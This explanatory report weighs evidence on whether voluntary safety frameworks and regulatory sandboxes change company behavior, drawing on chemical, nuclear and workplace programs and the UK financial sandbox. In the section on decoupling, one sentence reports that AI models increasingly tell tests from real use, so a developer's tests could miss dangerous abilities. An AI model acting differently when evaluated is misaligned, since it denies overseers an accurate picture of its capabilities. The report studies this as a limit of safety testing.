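# Do Voluntary Frameworks and Regulatory Sandboxes Make AI Companies Behave More Safely?

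## What the two tools are and how to tell whether they change behavior

Voluntary frameworks and regulatory sandboxes are two ways for a government to influence companies without first passing a new binding rule. A voluntary framework is a set of safety practices that a company adopts, or promises to adopt, though no law requires it. A regulatory sandbox is a program in which a regulator lets selected firms test a product for a limited time under supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. Chemical makers and nuclear operators worked under voluntary programs long before AI companies did, and financial regulators built the first sandboxes in the 2010s. Supporters and critics of both tools disagree about whether participating companies behave more safely than they otherwise would or mainly gain a way to look responsible.

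### The terms

Voluntary frameworks are a form of soft law, which consists of pledges, codes, standards and guidance that set expectations but carry no legal penalty of their own. The AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, are an example. AI governance relies heavily on such documents. Only one of the main international instruments listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is a binding treaty, a Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 181 recommendations and 121 requirements in national documents, and most of the 94 provisions worded as "must" appear outside hard law.

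In 2023 the White House got 15 AI companies to agree to a voluntary framework of eight commitments, including making sure their products were safe before release. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. Financial firms could test new products with temporary relief from some requirements, and by the early 2020s over 70 jurisdictions had sandboxes, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). *Article 57* of the EU AI Act applies the idea to AI. A company and a national authority agree on a written plan, and the company then develops or tests its system under the authority's supervision. Marcelin's survey of the member states, *AI regulatory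 sandboxes* (2026), found Spain furthest along, with a sandbox that opened in 2025 and admitted 12 high-risk AI systems.

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that California's law defines the term more precisely, covering any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, and treats those with annual revenue above $500 million as "large."

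A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, commits the company to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous ability until its safeguards meet a set standard. A level that triggers such a commitment is called a capability threshold. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

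### Why governments offer these tools and why firms accept

The usual argument for voluntary codes is speed. The best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A company can adopt a voluntary code at once and amend it quickly. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) sets this advantage against the complaint that such codes are tokenistic. Some agencies also lack the legal power to order what they want, or face a legislature too divided to grant it. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of research on environmental programs, found that governments can often create a voluntary program by administrative action, without going through the legislature.

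Officials also usually know less than managers about where a firm could cut risk most cheaply. The gap is wide in AI because leading developers use internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can examine. A sandbox narrows it a little by letting the regulator look closely at a product, which also gives the regulator some evidence on whether the rules need changing.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent about $352 million on its voluntary programs in 2006. Coglianese and Nash also describe a worry that politicians may feel less pressure to regulate a problem if a voluntary program seems to be dealing with it.

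One of the main reasons firms join voluntary programs is to head off that regulation. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* cites a European Commission survey in which roughly two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to avoid or postpone regulation as the most important benefit of a voluntary agreement. Reputation also matters. Firms that joined environmental programs tended to spend more on advertising, and their managers often saw environmental leadership as part of the company's identity. Firms that enter sandboxes want more practical help, in the form of advice on how the law applies to them. They may also hope to reassure investors. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) reports a positive correlation between the opening of a sandbox and venture investment in financial technology, but notes that there is little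 empirical research on whether sandboxes work.

These motives make it hard to find out whether the tools change firms' behavior by asking the firms. A firm that joined a voluntary framework to prevent a law has an interest in persuading officials that it would behave well without the law.

### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about a scheme comes in four kinds: participation (a firm joined), disclosure (it published something), practice (it acted differently), and outcome (it caused less harm or risk). A firm can join without publishing anything, publish without acting differently, or act differently without reducing harm or risk. Claims of success often rest on participation and disclosure because signatures and documents are easy to count.

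A firm can join a voluntary agreement without disclosing anything. In 1997, the European Commission studied 137 voluntary environmental agreements and found that 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results, and 47 did not require monitoring at all.

Firms can also disclose a great deal without changing their behavior. Coglianese and Nash describe a US government greenhouse gas registry whose members selectively reported reductions while their emissions rose. The EPA ran another program to honor environmental leaders, and the agency's inspector general found that many members had missed their commitments and that some had more violations and toxic releases than their sector's average.

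The step from practice to outcome fails less visibly. Canadian facilities that reported to a national pollution register cut the weight of their on-site releases by 30 percent between 1993 and 1998. Harrison and a colleague then weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, and the 30 percent fall became a 9 percent rise. The facilities were releasing less, but what they released was worse. (The register was compulsory, but the cuts it was supposed to encourage were not.)

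For frontier AI, this last step is the hardest to check. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks, and no standardized external audits. The catastrophes the frameworks address are also rare, so there are no yearly counts to compare. Evaluators have to rely on what developers do and on risk estimates that may be wrong.

Coglianese and Nash treat the effect of a program as the number of firms that join multiplied by the average change in each. Environmental programs often attracted too few firms. The EPA's leadership program had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities, and programs with the best rewards tended to attract the fewest firms because they had the strictest entry requirements. Frontier AI has so few developers that a short list of signatures can cover most of them,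 so the open question is how much each member changes its behavior.

### What would have happened anyway

To measure that change, an evaluator needs a counterfactual, which is what the same firm would have done without the scheme. Nobody can observe this, so evaluators usually use a group of similar firms that did not join as a substitute.

Suppose the members of a safety program had 100 incidents in the year before it began and 80 a few years later, while similar firms outside the program went from 100 to 70.

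| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Similar non-members | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Members, if they had followed the non-members' trend | 100 | 70 | −30 |

Looking only at the first row, one would credit the program with 20 fewer incidents. But something other than the program, perhaps better equipment or a new law, was bringing incidents down everywhere. Subtracting the non-members' change from the members' change gives

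(80 − 100) − (70 − 100) = −20 + 30 = +10.

A program that seemed to have cut incidents by 20 is associated with 10 more than expected. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The words "associated with" are needed because the calculation assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the program, as *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains. If the members were instead heading for 90 incidents, say because their plants were older, then the program prevented 10 and the conclusion reverses. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) calls the assumption untestable because it concerns what would have happened to the members without the program. Parallel movement in the years before the program makes the assumption more believable but cannot prove it.

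The comparison is also harder when the groups start at different levels. If the non-members had gone from 200 incidents to 140, they would have cut 60 incidents, or 30 percent. An evaluator who assumes equal falls in number would expect the members to go from 100 to 40, while one who assumes equal percentage falls would expect them to go to 70.

The most common threat to the assumption is a selection effect, which is a difference between members and non-members that existed before the scheme and explains why some joined. It can bias the result in either direction, and Harrison recounts that researchers who evaluated American energy-saving programs of the 1970s disagreed about which way it went. Some argued that the firms and households that signed up were those that could save energy most cheaply and would have done so anyway, which makes a program look better than it is. Another evaluator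 replied that those who joined needed the help most and would otherwise have done less than their neighbors, which makes it look worse. Harrison thinks the first error is more likely when a program offers recognition but no subsidy, as most AI pledges do.

The EPA's 33/50 program shows how much these corrections can matter. In 1991 the EPA asked companies to reduce their releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by the end of 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. By 1995 the total had fallen 55 percent, and the EPA and many others cited the program as a success. But Harrison noted that the EPA had measured from 1988, so more than a quarter of the reductions came before the program started. From 1990 to 1995 members cut their discharges by 55 percent, but non-members cut theirs by 36 percent. The members' extra reductions came to 11 percent of all releases and transfers in 1990.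 Two of the chemicals were ozone-depleting substances that a treaty already required firms to phase out, and these accounted for 27 percent of the reductions after 1990. Harrison concluded that the program had prompted a cut of less than 11 percent.

Other studies of 33/50 disagree with one another. Coglianese and Nash cite one study estimating that participation lowered toxic releases by about 28 percent in the first three years, and another finding that firms had made most of the reductions before the program existed. Some non-members may also have cut their releases because they saw the program as a sign of coming regulation. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the program's effect.

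Even a sound estimate only compares the program with no program. A government choosing between a pledge and a law also needs to know how the pledge compares with the law, because a voluntary program can improve on doing nothing and still achieve less than a rule would have. Harrison regards this second comparison as the hardest of all.

### Policies on paper, costly signals and capture

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" when a firm adopts a policy on paper but its daily practice stays the same. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied it through 25 interviews, most of them with people who worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The ethics workers' coworkers were friendly and said they wanted to help, but the companies organized work around product launches, and ethics workers struggled to get attention for anything that might delay one.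 They could seldom express their results in the metrics that decided rewards, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the study is better evidence of how decoupling happens than of how common it is.

Bromley and Powell argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that a different gap, in which an organization follows its policy but the policy fails to achieve its purpose, has become more common and matters more. AI testing is vulnerable to this gap. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could faithfully run every test in its safety framework and still miss a dangerous ability.

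A firm that joins a voluntary program for show may still change its behavior, depending on what the program requires. To enter 33/50, a company only had to write to the EPA pledging some reduction, and it got a certificate in return. Under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, a facility must set up a system for tracking its environmental impacts, and to be certified it must let an outside body check that system. A company that wants the certificate purely to impress customers still has to do that work. The benefit may be small, though. In one of the more careful studies that Coglianese and Nash review, certified facilities spent on average only one week less out of compliance with the law than others did.

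Promises that require little of a company can still have effects if people inside it use them. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes how employees can turn a symbolic commitment into an argument for real changes. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) treats a company as "ethics washing," or using ethics talk as a cover, when it fails to turn its principles into regular practice, not merely because it publishes them. A firm's motive for joining is therefore weak evidence about what it did afterwards.

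The regulator's conduct can change too, through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of the firms it oversees, at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler thought capture was the norm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology moves fast, the companies know far more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Voluntary programs and sandboxes add close cooperation between regulators and companies, and Harrison quotes two scholars of regulation who warned that the conditions that foster cooperation also favor capture.

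People allege regulatory capture far more often than they prove it. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, because the commission would come to take the railroads' view. Writers have quoted the letter as evidence of capture ever since. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it contains only a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter and does not show what the commission later did.

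Their own, stricter definition requires that regulation repeatedly turn away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended and worked for that result. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes the definition in full. This test matters for sandboxes because a regulator who relaxes a rule after months of working with a firm may have fallen under its influence, or may have learned that the rule protected nobody. Telling the two apart requires an independent measure of the public interest, and Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking it from the statutes that the regulator is supposed to carry out.

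## 1979 to 2013: Voluntary safety programs in chemicals, nuclear power and workplaces

The American nuclear and chemical industries both began policing themselves after disasters. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chemical makers set up Responsible Care after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Responsible Care is much easier to evaluate, because US law requires factories to report their toxic releases every year whether or not they belong to the program.

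### Responsible Care after Bhopal

The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. According to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a few well-publicized accidents, especially the one at Bhopal, damaged the reputation of every company in the industry. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful company's reputation therefore suffered when careless companies had accidents, and it could do little about this alone.

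The large companies turned to their trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output. In October 1989 it adopted Responsible Care and made the program a condition of membership. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, accidents inside the plant, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products, and emergency planning with neighbors. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted a version of the program, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

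The codes required companies to set up certain procedures but let each company choose its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, but nobody outside the company checked that progress. The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. It instead offered help to companies that were falling behind, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law was part of the reason the association had not expelled anyone, since it limits how far competitors can punish one another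 for breaking a joint agreement.

Scholars disagreed about whether a program like this could work. Many economists expected it to attract bad performers, who could benefit from the other members' good reputation, and members to do less than they had promised because nobody would catch them. Other scholars thought that informal pressure could replace penalties. The association held thousands of meetings a year at which companies traded advice, and executives whose plants lagged could expect some embarrassment in front of their peers. Managers might also come to accept the codes as the normal way to run a plant.

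### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, using the government's Toxic Release Inventory for 1987 to 1996. Their data included 130 Responsible Care members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, taking the weights from a federal rule that sets how large an accidental spill must be before a company has to report it. A plant's total for the year was

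E = Σ (pounds released of each chemical ÷ reportable quantity of that chemical).

One pound of a highly toxic substance such as arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, because those are their reportable quantities. King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release that year. They compared this estimate with the plant's actual releases to see whether it was dirtier or cleaner than its peers.

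The firms that joined were already dirtier than their peers, as well as larger and better known, and they operated in more polluting branches of the industry. Simply comparing pollution levels would have been biased against the program, so King and Lenox looked at how fast each firm improved.

Members of the program improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for factors such as size, visibility and starting level of pollution, but not when they used a fixed-effects model, which removes lasting differences between firms or plants by allowing each its own normal rate of improvement. Such a model can measure the program's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the program had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident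 that it had not sped it up.

They also compared the years before and after the program began. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, and its total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the decade. But members improved no faster than they had before 1990, and the acceleration came from non-members. Responsible Care may have caused this by turning the attention of regulators and campaigners toward companies outside it. If so, a comparison of members with non-members would count that benefit against the program. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than others did, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990 than they were.

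*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered a longer period, used a different method and reached a harsher conclusion. It studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to statistically equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

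Their method addresses the selection effect. They used what economists call an instrumental variable, something that makes a firm more likely to join but does not itself change pollution at the plant under study. For firms with several plants, they used the circumstances of the firm's other plants. Suppose local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Membership covers all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana, where the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change anything. If pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana nevertheless changes when pressure elsewhere pushes their owners into the program, the program is the likely cause.

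The argument fails if events in New Jersey affect Louisiana in some other way. If Dow developed a cleaner process for its New Jersey plant and then installed it in Louisiana, the program would look better than it was, so this cannot explain the bad result. But Dow might also move some production from New Jersey to Louisiana, which would make the program look worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for such problems, but the tests cannot rule out all of them. About a quarter of the plants belonged to firms with only one plant, so the researchers had to use other instruments for these, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

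The exact figure is less reliable than the direction of the effect. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample of 2,735 plants and measured pollution relative to each plant's number of employees. It found no improvement on average, and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in only some versions of the analysis. Before statistical adjustment, this measure fell during the 1990s by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants and by 2.6 percent a year at other plants. Those trends alone would suggest that the program worked, so the case against it depends on the adjustments. Still, neither the draft nor the later version found that the program made the average member's plant cleaner.

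Responsible Care covered accidents as well as pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. So the program seems to have helped with accidents but not pollution, though it had no outside checks or real penalties for either. This is likely because companies have more reason to take advice on preventing explosions, which destroy their own equipment and injure their own workers, than on preventing routine releases, which mostly harm other people.

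The industry eventually added outside checks. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's response when Lenox presented the pollution findings again that year. The industry said it had replaced the old codes with a modernized management system and added a compulsory security program with third-party verification. From 2005, all members had to obtain certification from an independent auditor. The two pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, so they cannot show whether certification helped. They also cannot show whether the lack of certification caused the poor results, because they had no certified version of the program for comparison. The small benefit of ISO 14001 certification is a reason to expect a modest gain at most.

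### How much of the 33/50 reduction belonged to the program

Unlike Responsible Care, the EPA's 33/50 program came from a regulator and had a numerical target. In its final report, EPA (1999) announced that in 1994, a year early, companies had met the goal of cutting releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals by 50 percent, "primarily through program participants' efforts." By 1995 the total had fallen by 824 million pounds.

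The agency's own figures make it possible to divide up that total.

| Part of the reduction from 1988 to 1995 | Million pounds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts made before the program, 1988 to 1990 | 231 | 28% |
| Cuts by non-members, 1990 to 1995 | 187 | 23% |
| Cuts members would have made by matching the non-members' percentage | 266 | 32% |
| Further cuts by members | 139 | 17% |
| Total (parts do not add exactly because of rounding) | 824 | 100% |

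Only the 139 million pounds in the fourth row could be the program's effect. This is Harrison's 11 percent expressed in pounds, and the same cautions about ozone-depleting chemicals and influence on non-members apply.

Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, had raised the same problem while the program was still running. GAO (1994) found that about 40 percent of the reductions up to 1992 came before the program's launch in February 1991, and that companies outside it had reported about 26 percent. (These shares overlap, because non-members also made cuts before 1991. The first is higher than the 28 percent in the table because GAO was dividing a smaller total.)

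GAO doubted the underlying numbers as well. Companies estimated their own releases, and neither the EPA nor the states had to verify them. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) described "paper" reductions in the Toxic Release Inventory that came from changes in how companies counted. A facility in Virginia reported that its methanol releases had dropped from 6.1 million to 2.4 million pounds in one year, but state officials found that it had only changed how it estimated them. Methanol was not one of the 17 chemicals, but the program measured its progress with the same inventory. Other reductions were real but came from plants cutting production or closing, not from safer practice.

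Only 13 percent of eligible companies joined, but the EPA concentrated on the 500 or so with the largest releases and persuaded 64 percent of those. Members accounted for more than 60 percent of the pollution that the program targeted. The EPA could compare pledges with results for 779 companies, and 593 of them met or exceeded their pledges. The other 186 had promised to cut 54 million pounds but cut only 14 million, and their releases rose slightly while the program was running. Companies faced no penalty for missing a pledge or for withdrawing after making one.

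Some companies joined 33/50 without signing up all their plants. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, later used this to compare plants within participating companies, with a sample of 2,034 plants at 197 companies. Plants that made a commitment did not reduce their releases more than equivalent plants that made none. This is good evidence that a plant's own commitment had little effect on its releases. It is weaker evidence about the program as a whole, because a company that had promised to cut its pollution could do so at plants that had not signed.

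Bi and Khanna (2012) also used data on individual plants, but they included plants whose owners had stayed out of the program, and they found that participation reduced releases. There is also some evidence that participants changed their practices. According to *Inducing pollution prevention adoption*, they were 38 percent more likely than non-participants to adopt pollution prevention practices, such as replacing a toxic material with a safer one. So the program probably changed what some plants did but accounted for only a small part of the reduction that the EPA announced.

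### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was far more intrusive than either chemical program. Every US utility that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities visits each plant. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, write up the weaknesses they find and grade the plant.

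INPO does not publish the grades but shows them to the utilities' chief executives at a yearly meeting. An executive whose plant is badly run must therefore face colleagues who know about it and who would suffer from an accident there. Responsible Care's organizers also relied on embarrassment, but their members graded themselves. INPO's grades are more credible because people from outside the company have inspected the plant.

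A bad grade can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures the plants against damage, considers INPO's evaluations when it sets them. The utilities jointly own this insurer, so they help pay for damage at one another's plants. Each utility therefore has a financial reason, in addition to the industry's shared reputation, to want the others inspected properly.

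The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order a plant to shut down. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO in 1994, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet." King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. Two referrals are not many, but a utility that ignores INPO's inspectors knows they can go to an agency that can close the plant.

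Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His book, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes closely how the institute worked and argues persuasively that utilities took its inspections seriously. But INPO's effect on safety cannot be estimated the way Responsible Care's was, because every utility joined, leaving no similar plants for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a general difficulty with programs in concentrated industries. The plants would probably have become somewhat safer without INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators were gaining experience. Serious accidents are too rare for their number to settle the question. The evidence that INPO changed practice is fairly strong, but nobody knows how much of the later improvement in safety was due to it.

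INPO also had advantages that programs in most industries lack. King and Lenox note that it had fewer members than Responsible Care. Government regulation had reduced competition between utilities, so a utility that spent more on safety or shared what it had learned was less likely to lose business to another member.

### When companies keep their promises

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines the regulator's role across a much wider group of workplaces, using data on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these facilities had committed to police their own compliance, and the study examines which of those later improved.

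Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel suggest that managers who make a promise freely may come to see keeping it as the right thing to do, while those who make it under threat may do only enough to remove the threat. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their word, which is a problem for any scheme meant to reform the worst companies.

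The design cannot prove that surveillance caused the improvement, because regulators choose whom to inspect and facilities choose whether to commit to self-regulation. But the findings fit the history of INPO, whose members also worked under close inspection by a government agency. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful alongside ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

These studies suggest four conditions to look for in a voluntary program: outside checks, penalties, a regulator's attention, and a risk that one member's accident will hurt the others. The three programs met these conditions to very different degrees.

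| | Responsible Care before 2002 | 33/50 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | None on compliance with the codes | Compulsory public reporting of releases, without verification | Regular inspections by INPO staff and people from other utilities |
| Penalties | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | None | Higher insurance premiums, possible referral to the NRC |
| Regulator's attention | No formal link to the program | The EPA ran the program and publicized members' results | The NRC inspected the same plants and could close them |
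| Shared exposure | Reputation | Little | Reputation and insurance costs |

Outside checks matter because a company can easily adjust its own account of its progress. King and Lenox argue that outside checkers must be independent of the industry and informed enough to judge an individual firm. The second requirement is often harder to meet. King and Lenox could do their own research only because the law required chemical plants to report their releases, and they doubt that anyone could have done it in most other industries. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* likewise lists clear and impartial evaluation among the features of effective programs. An AI company's promise to test its models is hard to trust if the company also chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. Letting outsiders examine the models and the records makes the promise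 more credible.

Companies in a voluntary program need to expect a penalty if they break their promises, but it need not be a fine. An insurer can raise a premium, an association can expel a member, and a buyer can refuse to buy. An association that has never expelled anyone gives its members little reason to expect a penalty. Trade associations are poorly placed to punish their members because the members fund and run them, and because of the antitrust concerns that held back the chemical makers. A promise is therefore weak if breaking it brings only the disapproval of other signatories, unless they have a strong reason of their own to insist that it be kept.

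A regulator's attention can supply what the association lacks, but it has to continue after the company makes its promise. Short and Toffel found that surveillance helped, while promises made under an explicit threat did worse. A government that threatens AI companies with a law, gets them to sign commitments and then stops monitoring them would repeat the less successful pattern.

Companies have a reason to police one another when one company's failure can hurt them all, but this shared risk may not make them safer. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself. Each company is then tempted to leave self-regulation to the others. King and Lenox add that the chemical makers shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing public opinion as well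 as by reducing pollution. The nuclear utilities also shared repair bills, which no publicity campaign would have reduced. AI developers have a reason to watch each other if an accident at one would bring strict rules or heavy losses on all of them, but they may welcome a rival's accident if it would mainly hurt that rival's standing.

Three programs are too few to show which of the four conditions makes a voluntary program effective. INPO met all four and also had few members and little competition, any of which might explain its success. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents while meeting hardly any of the conditions, so they are not strictly necessary where safety is already in a company's own interest. They matter most where a company can save money by taking a risk that falls on other people. Frontier AI developers are few, as the nuclear utilities were, but they compete hard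 for customers and investors, and a developer that delays a release to make it safer may lose both to a rival.

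## 2015 to 2024: What financial sandboxes did for the firms that entered

A firm in a financial sandbox gets much closer attention from its regulator than the members of Responsible Care or 33/50 did. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which set out its plan for a sandbox in November 2015, assigns a case officer to each firm and legally limits what the firm may do during its test. If supervision makes firms more careful, a sandbox should be a good place to observe that effect. But most of the research is about whether sandbox firms raised more money and stayed in business.

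### The steps of a sandbox test

The FCA admits firms in groups called cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five entry criteria. The firm must carry out or support financial business in the UK, need the sandbox to test its product, and be ready to begin testing. The product must be genuinely innovative and offer consumers an identifiable benefit.

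Each firm that gets in works with its case officer on a test plan, which sets the scale of the test and what would count as success. The FCA also reviews the firm's technology and its protection against cyberattacks.

Start-ups usually need a license as well, because regulated financial activities in the UK require the FCA's authorization. The sandbox offers them a restricted authorization that covers only the test. According to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), a start-up must meet the same basic conditions as any other applicant, but the FCA judges it by the scale of the test and can limit the number or type of customers. The FCA can also waive a rule, give guidance on how a rule applies, or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action. In the first year it used restricted authorization most often, so most start-ups in the sandbox worked under a small-scale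 license rather than outside the rules.

Some businesses could not qualify for even the small-scale license. Start-ups that wanted to insure customers themselves often could not meet the entry requirements for insurers, so their alternative was to sell policies backed by an established company.

Every firm must have an exit plan for ending the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. The FCA and the firm then agree on further safeguards to suit the product.

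| Product | Risk to customers | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Money transfers abroad through a digital currency | The money could disappear on the way | A guarantee of a full refund |
| A promise to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend 95 percent of its value without interest | The firm could run out of money for the loans | Extra capital, beyond what regulations required |
| Automated financial advice | The advice could be unsuitable | An instruction not to act on the advice until a qualified adviser had checked it |
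| Bicycle insurance priced each month according to customers' claims | A month with many claims could bring a large bill | A cap on the monthly premium |

The firm reports to the FCA during the test and submits a final report on the results. A start-up that wants to continue then usually applies for full authorization. In the first year, one firm used its exit plan because too few customers had signed up.

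These safeguards changed what firms did during their tests, which a 33/50 certificate could not guarantee. Whether they made customers safer depends on what each firm would have done without the sandbox. Some start-ups would never have launched, so their tests exposed a limited number of customers to a new risk, with some protection. Others would have gone through ordinary authorization, which takes longer but requires a firm to be ready for business at full scale.

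### Who got in

The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied to the first two cohorts. By October 2017, 41 of the 50 had run or were running a test. The other nine could not, some because they had not found a partner they needed. Banks also refused to open accounts for several sandbox firms, especially those using distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies.

The FCA later became slightly more selective. Its *10 Year Anniversary* report counts 629 applications up to the end of 2023, of which the FCA accepted 172, or 27 percent. Many accepted firms never ran a test. Among wholesale firms, which serve other businesses rather than the public, only 44 percent ran one.

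Most entrants were start-ups that the FCA had not yet authorized. London firms submitted about 60 percent of the 376 applications for the first five cohorts, and about a third of applications came from retail banking, including payments. Only about 3 percent of the firms in the first four cohorts had female founders. Large companies submitted 29 applications, and *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox* (McKee and Troullinou, 2022) lists Barclays, NatWest, Nationwide and the London Stock Exchange Group among those that tested products. About half of all tests paired a start-up with an established firm.

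The consultancy Deloitte (2018) interviewed sandbox firms, most of which had found the authorization process fairly daunting. Founders who had worked in finance found it much easier, while those from technology companies had to spend heavily on lawyers and compliance advisers. Deloitte also surveyed current and former participants and found that firms wanted clearer information about how they would leave the sandbox.

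Sandbox firms are therefore unusual. They have a product nearly ready for sale, want the regulator's approval, and are willing to let an official examine their plans. A firm that hopes to escape the regulator's notice has no reason to apply, which limits what a sandbox can do about the least responsible firms. Such firms were also the least likely to keep their promises in Short and Toffel's study of American workplaces.

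### The regulator's figures

The FCA's 2017 report described the sandbox's first year as an early success. Three quarters of the firms in the first cohort completed their tests, and about 90 percent of those were continuing toward a wider launch. At least 40 percent of the firms that completed testing received investment during or after the test. Most firms with a restricted authorization later got a full one. About a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort made significant changes to their business model before launching.

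The 90 percent figure leaves out firms that did not finish testing. If 75 percent completed it and 90 percent of those continued, about two thirds of the accepted firms were on their way to a launch. More importantly, none of these figures has a comparison group. The FCA chose these firms partly because they were ready, and similar start-ups outside the sandbox may have launched and raised money just as often.

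In one 2019 comparison, the FCA found that about two years after the first cohort entered, 76 percent of the firms that had tested were still active in the UK, compared with 57 percent of those that had applied but not got in. This is better evidence, but the FCA had turned down firms it thought were not ready or not innovative enough, and such firms would probably have failed more often anyway. The agency acknowledged that it could not always identify a clear counterfactual, and that it was very difficult to prove its support had caused firms to do better.

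The FCA described its results less carefully in a speech than in its evaluation. The evaluation reported that some groups of sandbox firms got authorization about 40 percent faster than usual, but warned that the samples were small and that the figure excluded weeks of help before each firm applied. In *Deeds not words*, a speech on the day the evaluation came out, the FCA said that such firms had come to market 40 percent faster than equivalent firms. The evaluation also found that 17 of 44 start-ups, or 39 percent, had received investment or been bought by another company. The FCA called this "almost half" in the speech.

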